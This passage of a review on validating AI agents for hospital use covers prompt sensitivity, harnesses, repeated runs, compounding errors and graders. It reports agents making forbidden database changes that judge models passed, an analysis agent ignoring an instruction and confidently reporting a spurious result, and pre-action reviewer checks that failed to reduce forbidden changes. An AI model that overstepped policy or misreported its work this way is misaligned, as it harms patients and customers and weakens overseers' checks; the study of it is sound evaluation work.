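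Researchers can also compare the imported model with one trained locally. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* tested readmission predictions on records from a Boston hospital. The AUC of a model fine-tuned in New York was within 1.2 percentage points of that of the same model fine-tuned on the Boston hospital's own data. A hospital deciding whether to build its own version would find that difference more useful than the drop in the imported model's score from New York to Boston.

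### Liver MRI reports and a prompt written for one hospital

Most hospitals that use a language model will write a prompt containing a good deal of local knowledge and will never fine-tune the model. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *From Prompt Optimization to Multi-Dimensional Credibility Evaluation*, tested what happens when such a prompt is used at another hospital. They gave models the findings from a liver MRI report, in which a radiologist describes what the scan shows, and asked for the diagnostic conclusion. The reference answer was the conclusion in the original report.

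The main centre was a university hospital in Chongqing, where the team compared prompts on 15,127 reports. The fullest prompts included a ranked list of diagnoses with malignant tumours at the top, a checklist, formatting rules, diagnostic principles and up to 25 example reports. DeepSeek-V3's score rose from 0.217 with a short description of the task to 0.755 with the full instructions and ten examples.

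Those scores are composites of three parts:

$$\text{Composite} = 0.4\,S + 0.2\,D + 0.4\,O$$

Style similarity, $S$, measures how close the model's whole text is to the radiologist's. A small language model converts both texts into vectors, and $S$ is the cosine of the angle between them. $D$ is the share of diagnostic terms in the radiologist's conclusion, taken from the institution's own list, that also appear in the model's. It does not penalize wrong diagnoses that the model adds. Half of $O$, the ordering score, depends on the first diagnosis, and the other half depends on whether the rest appear within one line of where the radiologist put them. The team gave $D$ the lowest weight because a mismatch in wording need not be a clinical error.

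They then tested Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3 on 1,009 reports from an external hospital. The main-centre scores in the first row come from a sample of 5,000 reports.

| Prompt | Kimi-K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main centre: original, 25 examples | 0.770 | 0.761 | Original |
| External: original, no examples | 0.615 | 0.651 | Original |
| External: original, 25 main-centre examples | 0.673 | 0.691 | Original |
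| External: local terminology, 25 main-centre examples | 0.723 | 0.715 | Original |
| External: local terminology, no examples | 0.703 | 0.692 | Accepts synonyms |
| External: local terminology, 25 local examples | 0.774 | 0.768 | Accepts synonyms |

When the full prompt was moved unchanged, its score fell by about 0.10 with Kimi-K2 and 0.07 with DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek-V3 loss looks rather different when the score is broken into its parts.

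| DeepSeek-V3, original prompt with 25 examples | Main centre | External hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Style similarity | 0.733 | 0.768 |
| Diagnostic terms | 0.713 | 0.547 |
| Ordering | 0.813 | 0.687 |
| First diagnosis correct | 0.812 | 0.825 |

The model got the first diagnosis right slightly more often at the external hospital. Its style was also closer to the local radiologists', even though every example in the prompt came from Chongqing. The composite score fell because the model did worse on diagnostic terms and on the order of the diagnoses further down the list.

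Both of these depend partly on convention. Radiologists at two hospitals might list cirrhosis and a benign tumour in opposite orders without either being wrong about the patient. The formula was the same at both hospitals, but a lost point could mean a missed diagnosis at one and an unfamiliar word at the other. The definition of $R$ requires the loss function to mean the same thing at both sites, and here it probably didn't. Judged only on the first diagnosis, DeepSeek-V3 transferred well, but its score on the full list of terms dropped by almost a quarter.

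Adapting the terminology and the ranked list to the external hospital recovered about half of Kimi-K2's loss and a third of DeepSeek-V3's. Scores were highest with examples from that hospital, and the team concludes that such examples bring a further gain. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the scoring changed in the same step to accept synonyms, which can raise the scores for terms and ordering whatever the prompt contains.

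Style similarity doesn't depend on synonyms, so it allows a fairer comparison. On this measure, Kimi-K2 scored 0.789 with the main centre's examples and 0.788 with local ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the two averages and their standard deviations are identical to four decimal places. Two different prompts would almost never produce that, so the table may contain a copying error or old outputs scored a second time. The Kimi-K2 results do support the smaller claim that local examples are better than none. Under the new scoring, 25 local examples raised its score from 0.703 to 0.774.

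Two radiologists graded 800 reports for the study, and their grades rose with the composite score, but all 800 reports came from four of the original prompts. Having radiologists grade reports from the adapted prompts could have settled whether those reports were medically better.

### When a rewritten prompt makes a new system

Only the test of the unchanged prompts is an external validation. Once the team had rewritten the terminology to suit the external hospital, it was testing a system adapted to that hospital. The test with 25 local reports in the prompt is closer to an internal validation, because the examples and the test cases come from the same hospital. Validating that version externally would require testing it unchanged at a third hospital, where it might well do worse than the original.

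Predictive models raise the same issue. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* describes a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Without adaptation, the model had AUCs of 0.834 and 0.868 on two outside databases and 0.489, no better than chance, on a third from Amsterdam. After local adaptation, the AUC was between 0.955 and 0.986. These higher figures are encouraging for a hospital that can adapt the model, but they would badly mislead one that planned to install it unchanged.

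It is more useful to treat a locally changed prompt as the same system if people fixed the rule for local changes before they saw the test cases. If every change made a new system, nobody could learn anything from anyone else's tests. For example, a vendor might tell each hospital to insert its name, its list of diagnoses and 25 reports drawn at random from the previous year. Filling in those blanks is then part of the product, and a test at a new hospital externally validates the installation procedure, provided that the 25 reports stay out of the test set. On this reading, the liver study tested one such procedure at one hospital, so it can't show how much the result would vary across hospitals. If staff instead read through the errors and reword the prompt until they go away, they are developing a system and need fresh cases to test it.

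*Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this second kind of rewriting can achieve. The study used language models to remove identifying information from 100 cancer notes at Texas Children's Hospital. The first prompt listed the 18 categories of identifier in US privacy rules. With this prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of 5,322 identifiers, including 61 local ones, such as the abbreviation "TCH" or the name of a hospital building. With a second prompt that named four categories of local identifier, local misses fell from 61 to 13.

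Overall recall rose from 0.958 to 0.975, but precision fell from 0.881 to 0.807 because the model also began to remove ordinary clinical content. A third prompt, with examples of what not to remove, raised precision to 0.829.

The team wrote the additions after studying errors in the same 100 notes, and it acknowledges that the gains are in-sample. Such gains can shrink elsewhere. In *Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models With Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, improvements from fine-tuning on heart ultrasound reports did not consistently carry over to 113 cases from Duke. The Texas prompt is also harder to reuse because "TCH" doesn't identify anything at a hospital in Ohio. The general advice to look for abbreviations and building names might still help there, but nobody has tested it.

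The project's own labels also proved faulty. The models had removed 414 items that the human annotators had not marked, and the scoring counted these as mistakes. An expert reviewed 49 of them and found that all were real identifiers. The team then re-annotated the ten notes with the largest disagreements, which added 227 identifiers to the original 1,531. On those ten notes, the first prompt's recall fell from 0.972 to 0.847, although the model's output was no worse. Because the team chose these notes for their disagreements, the size of the drop does not apply to all 100. But it shows that reference labels can omit the same kinds of identifier as the prompt. A second hospital that labelled its notes from the same 18 categories could therefore confirm an excellent score and still miss those identifiers.

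### A model that disappeared before the second test

Deng's team could keep using its model because it had the weights. A hospital that rents a model depends on the vendor to keep it available, and *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* warns that vendors routinely retire commercial versions. One version was retired during an external validation.

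*AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models as doctors in simulated consultations. Another program played the patient, drawing its answers from a real medical record. Each model could ask up to 15 questions, one at a time, before it had to give a diagnosis and a treatment plan. GPT-5 then compared each consultation with the record and scored it out of 5 on eight scales, taking off points for listed failures.

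The main test used the records of 437 American intensive care patients. The external tests used the same prompts and scoring rules on two additional groups: 119 patients from published case reports and 67 from a Chinese hospital, most of them adolescents receiving psychological care. Claude 4.0 Sonnet was no longer accessible by then, so the external tests covered only the other 11 models.

External results for a newer version of a model are a poor substitute for results on the version a hospital has validated. Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the same overall score in the main test, 3.51, but the newer model reached the correct diagnosis more often (62% of cases against 51%) and was worse at following up vague answers (2.61 against 3.22). A hospital that had validated the older model and applied the newer one's external results to it would have overestimated its diagnostic accuracy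 and underestimated its ability to follow up vague answers.

For the remaining models, overall scores barely changed. GPT-5.5 averaged 3.76 in the main test, 3.71 on the case reports and 3.75 on the Chinese records. As with the liver scores, individual scores changed more than the average. On the Chinese records, GPT-5.5's score for covering the necessary information fell from 2.48 to 1.44, but higher scores for medication and for handling vague answers offset most of the drop. Niu and colleagues take the stable rankings as evidence that their test is robust. That is fair for comparing models, but a psychiatric ward choosing one would care more about the low score for covering the necessary information.

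### Choosing what to ask

Researchers can externally validate a language model much as they would a sepsis score, provided they fix the task, the label and the configuration. The results have the usual limits of external validation. In Yunnan they were good, but the models there and in Bern received complete documents and answered questions that researchers had set. The ward agent, by contrast, has to choose which records to request, and the nurse decides what to ask it.

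The simulated consultations show some of what the easier tests leave out. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score and almost never repeated a question, but it failed to cover the patient's past medical history in 93% of consultations. Most of the 12 models failed to follow up an uncertain answer in more than 90% of consultations. When Niu and colleagues looked only at 190 consultations in which the models had gathered enough information, every model's diagnosis score was 0.15 to 0.28 points higher, while medication scores hardly changed. Those patients may also have been easier to diagnose, so asking better questions in the other consultations might not have raised diagnosis scores by as much.

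A test on complete records won't reveal whether the ward agent fails to request the lab orders, however many hospitals take part. Even the simulated consultations fixed the task in advance, since every model had to reach a diagnosis and a treatment plan. But a nurse might ask the agent to explain a drug interaction, draft a letter to a family or decide which of two patients to see first. Testing the agent on a second hospital's reports and scoring its answers against reference conclusions doesn't measure how often it would get those tasks right.

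## Controlled experiments: prompts, agent software and multi-step runs

Moving an agent to a second hospital changes many things at once, including the tasks, records, instructions and users. If the agent's score drops, it is hard to tell which change caused it. In a controlled experiment, researchers keep the model and tasks the same and change one thing, such as the wording of a prompt. Most of these experiments use coding, web browsing or customer service tasks, where software can check many of the results, so they offer only indirect evidence about an agent on a hospital ward.

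### Prompt wording and format

In an early study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the format of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and kept the meaning the same. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model released that year, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. The effect persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. How well a format worked for one model only weakly predicted how well it would work for another.

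Lin describes a more recent case in which GPT models appeared to have human-like moral preferences. Many of these preferences reversed when researchers relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Psychologists would call this poor parallel-forms reliability, because two versions of a test that should be equivalent gave different results.

Some of the sensitivity came from the scoring. A program that looks for the letter B will mark a model wrong if it writes out the text of option B instead. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers twice, first with the usual rigid methods and then with another language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 under rigid scoring, with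 a standard deviation of 0.28. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17 under the judge. That is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 prompts, so it is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

Those averages hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on a set of very hard science questions the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues read these results as evidence of stability, which is fair when comparing average scores, but a nurse who asks a question in only one wording has more reason to care about the 27%.

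The models in that study were small or are now old. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and ranged up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning over several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the team used 26 of its airline tasks that earlier researchers had checked for errors. The team had GPT-4o rewrite each task's instructions in five equivalent ways, then divided the accuracy on the rewritten tasks by the accuracy on the originals. This ratio still varied substantially between models, and the newest ones showed only modest improvements. Rigid scoring is less likely to explain these results, at least on τ-bench, where an agent must take actions such as issuing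 refunds and cancelling bookings.

So sensitivity to wording has probably shrunk, but it has not gone away. The size of the change is hard to state because the 76-point figure was the worst case over many formats, while Rabanser and colleagues measured averages. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) still treats the problem as unsolved, although the 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts cited in its review comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, another model from 2023. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026), which analysed 132,000 prompt variations, also describes instability as an obstacle to trustworthy use.

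The ward agent receives standing instructions from the hospital and questions from nurses. The hospital can freeze the instructions but not the wording of the questions. A test should therefore use questions as nurses typed them, including abbreviations and misspellings, because tidying them up removes variation that the test needs to cover. Rewriting the standing instructions to suit a second hospital, as the liver MRI team did, is a larger change than any of these differences in wording.

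### Agent software

The harness determines which tools the model has, how much of the history it receives and what happens when a tool fails. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, costing about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks, they ran the same models with both a harness built for that benchmark and a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on fixing software. The general-purpose harness cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

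In the same study, two agents differed by two percentage points in accuracy on a web browsing benchmark, but one cost $171 to test and the other cost $1,577. The cheaper agent combined GPT-5 with a harness called SeeAct, and the other combined Claude Sonnet 4 with one called BrowserUse, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone. The benchmark does show that the best harness depends on the model. Claude models scored higher with BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models scored higher with SeeAct.

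Three experiments from 2026 changed only the harness. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues) used 642 software repair tasks, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) used 50 command-line tasks, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* used 15 retail tasks from τ-bench.

| Experiment | Model | Harnesses | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, 642 tasks | GLM-5.3 | 3 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
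| | Kimi K3 | 3 | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| | Inkling | 3 | 84.1% | 91.6% |
| Vats and Golev, 50 tasks | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 3 | 48% | 50% |
| | MiniMax M2.5 | 3 | 38% | 46% |
| *The Double Measurement Confound*, 15 tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 53% | 73% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 47% | 67% |
| | GPT-4o | 4 | 40% | 67% |

The largest gaps come from the smallest experiment, where a 27-point gap is four tasks out of 15 and rerunning a single cell could move the score by 13 points. The eight-point gap for MiniMax is also four tasks, with a confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. The gap for Inkling is about 48 tasks and is certainly real. Dan and colleagues found hardly any difference for the two stronger models, but those models solved nearly everything, so the harness could make little difference.

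Public leaderboards suggest much larger effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports that on the SWE-bench leaderboard for software repair, the median gap between the best and worst harness for the same model is 15.6 percentage points, and the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 29.8. But these comparisons were uncontrolled. Different teams submitted the entries at different times, and repeat submissions of the same model and harness differed by a median of 5.4 points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected developer-reported scores, which ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The narrower range for Claude Opus is consistent with the idea that stronger models depend less on their harness, although it mixes two models.

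Most harnesses may be about equally good, but a few fail badly. Rasheed, Sami and colleagues (2026) tested 22 of them under the same conditions in *Agentic Frameworks for Reasoning Tasks*, and 12 had average accuracies between 74.6% and 75.9%. The failures had little to do with reasoning. One harness cost $1,434 to run in a day because it kept retrying after it failed to extract answers. Another had not finished a benchmark after 11 days because its conversation history grew without limit.

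Token use can differ between harnesses even when scores don't. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one of Dan and colleagues' harnesses and 2.6 million under another. Vats and Golev report a far larger gap for Qwen, which used about 28,000 tokens per solved task under a harness called Goose and 1.15 million under one called OpenCode. This 40-fold ratio looks doubtful, although they consider it robust because it compares total tokens. The Goose figure works out at about 13,000 tokens per attempted task, or well under 1,000 per turn, which is too few if the harness sends the model its instructions and the growing history at every turn. Goose probably counts tokens differently.

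A model can also get the same score under two harnesses while failing different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks under each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so under each harness it must have solved six that it failed under the other. Some of these differences are probably due to chance variation between runs.

The kind of failure matters to a hospital as well. In Vats and Golev's experiment, when runs under Goose failed, it was usually because the agent got stuck and stopped. Under OpenHands-SDK, the agent submitted a plausible but wrong solution in 6 of 50 runs with one model and 8 of 50 with the other. This never happened under the other two harnesses. A ward agent that reports it can't find the lab orders takes a minute of the nurse's time, but one that wrongly reports that staff have sent blood cultures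 could delay treatment.

Anyone who picks a model from a leaderboard is also relying on the harness used to test it. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree in ranking the same models, where 1 is full agreement. It estimated agreement at 0.85 for the benchmark on reproducing papers and 0.15 for the one on web browsing, both with wide uncertainty. The paper recommends testing a model under several harnesses when the question is about the model itself. When the question is about an agent that someone will use, as it is for a hospital, the paper recommends treating the harness as part of the system. Vats and Golev likewise argue for scoring harness and model as a pair.

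### Repeated runs

A hospital might run an agent once on each of 300 questions and find that it answers 80% correctly. That doesn't reveal whether the agent would get the same questions right tomorrow. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$ and there are $T$ tasks, then

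$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten attempts and keep the one that works, but not a hospital that has to rely on every answer.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task $n$ times and counting the successes, $c$. The estimate for each task is the fraction of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. With four successes in five runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/10. Estimating pass^8 this way requires at least eight runs per task.

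Three agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^8:

| Chance of success | Average | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 80% | 17% | 0.36 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 80% | 51% | 0.52 |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1.00 |

The first agent's pass^8 is $0.8^8\approx0.17$, and the second's is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.6^8\approx0.51$. An agent with an average score of 80% can therefore have a pass^8 anywhere from 17% to 80%, depending on how its failures are spread over the tasks. The third agent may be the most useful of the three, since the hospital can find out which tasks it always fails and stop using it for them.

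The last column is a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. For each task they calculate $(2p_t-1)^2$, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time, then average over the tasks. They ran every task five times, with the temperature (which controls how randomly a model picks words) set to zero where the model allowed it. Runs still differed, partly because of rounding differences in the computation and the load on the vendor's servers.

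Outcome consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Over 24 months of releases, the team's overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, but an agent that fails the same tasks every time counts as consistent. The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness could have produced different results.

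For a fixed number of runs, repeating questions makes the average score less precise. Suppose a hospital can run the second agent in the table 600 times. If it runs 600 different questions once each, the standard error of the average score is about 1.6 percentage points. If it runs 120 questions five times each, the standard error is about 2.3 points, because repeating a question gives no information about questions the hospital didn't include. A sensible compromise is to run most questions once and repeat a random subset.

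### Compounding errors

An agent that takes several steps has several chances to go wrong. In the standard illustration, given by Benthall and Clark, an agent that gets each step right with probability 0.9 gets all four steps of a task right with probability $0.9^4\approx0.66$. By the same calculation, an agent would need to get each step right 99.7% of the time to succeed on 95% of 20-step tasks.

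Benthall and Clark call the example an "intuition pump", and it depends on two assumptions. One is that errors at different steps are independent. Without that assumption, an agent that gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time could get all four right in anywhere from 60% to 90% of runs. The figure is 90% if all the errors fall in the same runs, for instance because the agent misread the request at the start, and 60% if no two errors ever occur in the same run.

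The other assumption is that an error is final. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, each step effectively succeeds 95% of the time, and all four steps succeed 81% of the time. Kapoor and colleagues analysed agent logs from three benchmarks and found that, on two of them, almost every run, even among those that succeeded, had at least one failed tool call. Runs in which the agent corrected an error were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Correction may not have caused all of this difference, since errors could be easier to fix on easier tasks. Dan and colleagues adjusted for the harness, the programming language and the length of the run, and still found that testing the code after the last edit roughly doubled the odds of success.

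Agents can correct only the errors they detect. When Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or return error messages, most models lost little accuracy, because these faults are easy to detect. If the ward agent retrieves the wrong patient's vital signs, they will look like any other vital signs. The hospital should therefore expect the agent to recover from most technical faults and worry more about data that are wrong but plausible.

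### Scoring each stage of an eye-disease analysis

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* how errors of this kind can stay hidden. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a public dataset on 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. The researchers who published the original analysis had released their code, so Wu and colleagues could check the agent's work at every stage. In nine runs the agent only proposed research questions, in nine it wrote and carried out its own analysis plan, and in nine it carried out a detailed plan that the team supplied. The runs covered three ways of using Claude, from ordinary chat to a mode in which it works largely on its own.

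One part of the analysis measured how long eyes took to reach good vision. All nine of the agent's own plans chose suitable statistical methods, but seven of the nine runs analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. In at least six of those runs, the cause was a strict inequality that excluded eyes exactly on the boundary. The median time to good vision hardly changed, at 2.03 or 2.04 years, so checking only the median would have missed the error.

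A result can also look wrong when it isn't. The original analysis found a hazard ratio of 1.434, which means that eyes reached good vision about 43% faster for every five extra letters they could read on the chart at the start. In five runs, the agent calculated the ratio per letter and reported 1.075, which is nearly equivalent because $1.075^5\approx1.436$. A program that compared the two numbers would have failed those runs for an unusual choice of units and missed their actual mistake, which was the missing eyes.

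With the detailed plan, seven of the eight runs that finished now had the right number of eyes. The plan also contained an instruction, with reasons, to leave the number of injections out of the model, but the agent included it in all eight runs. In four of them the hazard ratio fell to between 1.22 and 1.26. In the other four it stayed close to the reference, so nobody could tell from the result that the agent had ignored the instruction.

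In one of the eight runs, the agent also split the records into 83,088 rows, while the reference had 35,949. This run reversed the direction of another result, and the agent confidently wrote in its summary that better starting vision was "paradoxically" linked to a shorter period of good vision. The paradox came from a coding error, which readers could not have discovered from the summary alone.

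Because the agent repeated its mistakes, running it again would not have exposed them. A hospital that ran the analysis three times in chat mode and used the most frequent result for the number of eyes would have used the wrong number. High consistency is reassuring only when someone has checked that the repeated answer is correct.

This was a small study of one agent and one dataset, and the reference was imperfect because the original code did not account for some patients contributing both eyes. But the method applies beyond eye disease. Suppose 90 of 100 test patients on the surgical wards need blood cultures. An agent that drafts an order for everyone, without looking at any records, gets 90% of the drafts right. Checking whether it opened the right patient's record, read the lab orders and found the right part of the protocol would show that it had done none of these.

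*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring the steps an agent takes as well as the final result. But the checks shouldn't require a fixed order of steps. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, and it makes no difference to a nurse whether the agent read the protocol before or after the lab orders.

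### From the laboratory to a new site

The hospital therefore has to test the model together with its configuration, over repeated runs, and check the steps as well as the answer. Adding up the laboratory effects is not a reliable way to predict how much an agent's performance will drop at another hospital. If rewording lowers the score by two points and a new harness lowers it by three, the total drop there will not necessarily be about five.

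The calculation fails because the effects depend on the mix of tasks, just as a risk model's average error depends on the mix of patients. If rewording an instruction lowers the score by 20 points on questions about free-text notes and has no effect on simple lookups, the average score falls by one point at a hospital where 5% of the questions concern free text and by ten points at one where half do. A laboratory's result would also depend on the mix of tasks in its benchmark.

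The prompts and harnesses in these experiments are also not a random sample of what hospitals use. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and researchers picked harnesses that were popular or easy to install. The spread of results across them is therefore unlike the prediction interval for the COVID-19 model, which was based on data from real patients.

In Dan and colleagues' experiment, the task explained 32% of the variation in success and failure, about a hundred times as much as the harness (0.3%). The model explained 2.7%. The remaining 65% was chance, or effects peculiar to one combination of task, model and harness, which can't be separated when each combination is run only once. A new hospital brings new tasks, so these figures give some idea of how much a laboratory leaves out when it keeps the tasks fixed, though the proportions would differ on other benchmarks.

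Moving an agent to a new site also introduces faults that nobody planned to test. In two of the three harnesses, the agent's version of Node, a program that runs JavaScript, differed from the one the grading software used. In 13 of the 5,778 runs, the agent rebuilt a component with its own version of Node and the grading software crashed, so the run counted as a failure. The mismatch hardly affected the scores in this experiment, but it could stop the agent from working at all at a hospital where every request depended on such a component.

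## Grading studies: judging success without a fixed label

A grader that runs properly but gives the wrong verdict is much harder to catch than a crash in the grading software, especially when nobody has recorded a true answer to compare the verdict with. Testers who have no label must use a substitute, and four are common.

| Grader | How it would grade the ward agent | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
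| Checked end state | A program compares the queue of draft orders with the correct one | Unsound advice in the text, or a correct draft based on the wrong patient's record |
| Written rubric | A person or a model ticks off criteria, such as "recommends blood cultures" | Errors that nobody anticipated when writing the criteria |
| Panel of experts | Several physicians read the answer and vote | Errors that show up only in the record, if the panel sees only the answer |
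| Language model as judge | A model reads the transcript and returns pass or fail | Wrong actions in a conversation that reads smoothly |

Checking the end state can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that developers often write software tests to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject a different fix that works equally well.

The labels used for predictive models can be disputed too, such as those for sepsis and pneumonia. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a study in which pathologists' readings of breast biopsies matched the reference 75% of the time, and only 48% of the time for borderline cases. Grading an agent's advice takes more judgement, though, because a pathologist only has to choose between a few categories, while the grader must also work out what a good answer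 to that question would contain.

### The judge that passed forbidden actions

In November 2026, *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compared several graders on the same runs from τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. In this benchmark, agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under a written policy. Agents built on GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini made 2,160 runs on 90 tasks. The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database, and any required actions, with a stored correct answer. The study compared this scoring with that of a language-model judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, which read the transcript without the policy or the correct answer. Companies often grade live agents this way because they have no stored answer.

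The judge graded every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with native scoring on only 56.2% of runs.

| Runs | Judge passed | Judge failed | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native scoring passed | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Native scoring failed | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| All | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

A judge that passed every run without reading it would have agreed with native scoring 53.4% of the time.

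Native scoring can be wrong too, so two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing any grader's verdict. They recorded whether the agent had handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the database or leave it alone. With the sample weighted to represent all 2,160 runs, native scoring matched their final labels on task correctness 82% of the time, and the judge matched them 58% of the time. Policy compliance was difficult to assess. The two people agreed on 65% of runs at first and 74% after they had clarified the criterion, and no grader did better than labelling every run compliant.

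In 11 of the 120 runs, the agent changed the database when it should have refused, and the judge passed all 11. In one of them, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. The judge still passed all 11 runs when it had the policy document. Showing it the full transcripts, which the main experiment had shortened, barely helped.

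GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, still passed 6 of the 11 without the policy. With the policy it failed all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs that the two people considered fully correct. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good runs from bad ones.

A simple rule that used no language model also caught all 11. It checked whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred. This result is unsurprising, because the study counted a run among the 11 only if an unexpected change had occurred, which is what the rule looks for. The two people found 53 runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught only 24 of these, while native scoring caught 40. In most of the runs the rule missed, a change was due and the agent got its content or timing wrong. The rule is still useful, because a hospital could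 easily list the kinds of question that should never produce a draft order and search its logs for exceptions.

These graders all assess a run after it has ended. The study also tested having another model review each change the agent proposed before it took effect. The reviewer could send the proposal back or, in the strictest version, block it. Without these checks, 11.1% of runs contained a forbidden change (19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop). The checks produced no statistically significant reduction.

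In two of the shop runs, the checks blocked or discouraged legitimate changes because the reviewing model was given a shortened version of the conversation. In one, the software cut each message after 800 characters, and the order status the reviewing model needed was at character 950. A check on the ward agent could fail in the same way if the culture result came at the end of a long lab report.

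### Code that passed its tests

Software tests are the best-known kind of checked end state. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers, who decide which changes enter an open-source project, review 296 code changes by AI agents for *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR estimates that they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Their reasons ranged from poor style to breaking other code and failing to fix the reported problem.

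Maintainers are inconsistent graders too. When METR gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided its acceptance rates by 0.68, so that 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the test score on average, compared with 35 points before it.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of passing review. Part of the gap also arises because tests check only whether the code does what they specify, while maintainers also have to keep working with the code afterwards.

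### Rubrics and physicians

In medicine, the most common replacement for a label is a rubric. OpenAI's HealthBench pairs health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and a language model usually grades the responses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rubrics detect errors. They took answers from OpenAI's o3 model, had another model insert a single medical error into each, and graded both versions. The two versions most often tied. Counting ties as half, the original had a 0.60 chance of scoring higher. A value of 0.5 would mean that the scores did not distinguish the two versions.

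Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics missed most often, although clinicians strongly agreed that these could change a patient's care. A rubric's writer might award points for recommending the right antibiotic but can't list every wrong dose. Checking each claim against a web search flagged about 78% of the inserted errors in a sample where the rubric had scored the original and altered answers equally. The search also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were correct. Inserted errors may differ from the ones models make on their own, but a high rubric score is poor evidence that an answer contains no dangerous mistake.

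Physicians could read the answers themselves, but they often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met one criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. That sounds low, but they marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people ticking boxes at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

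$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

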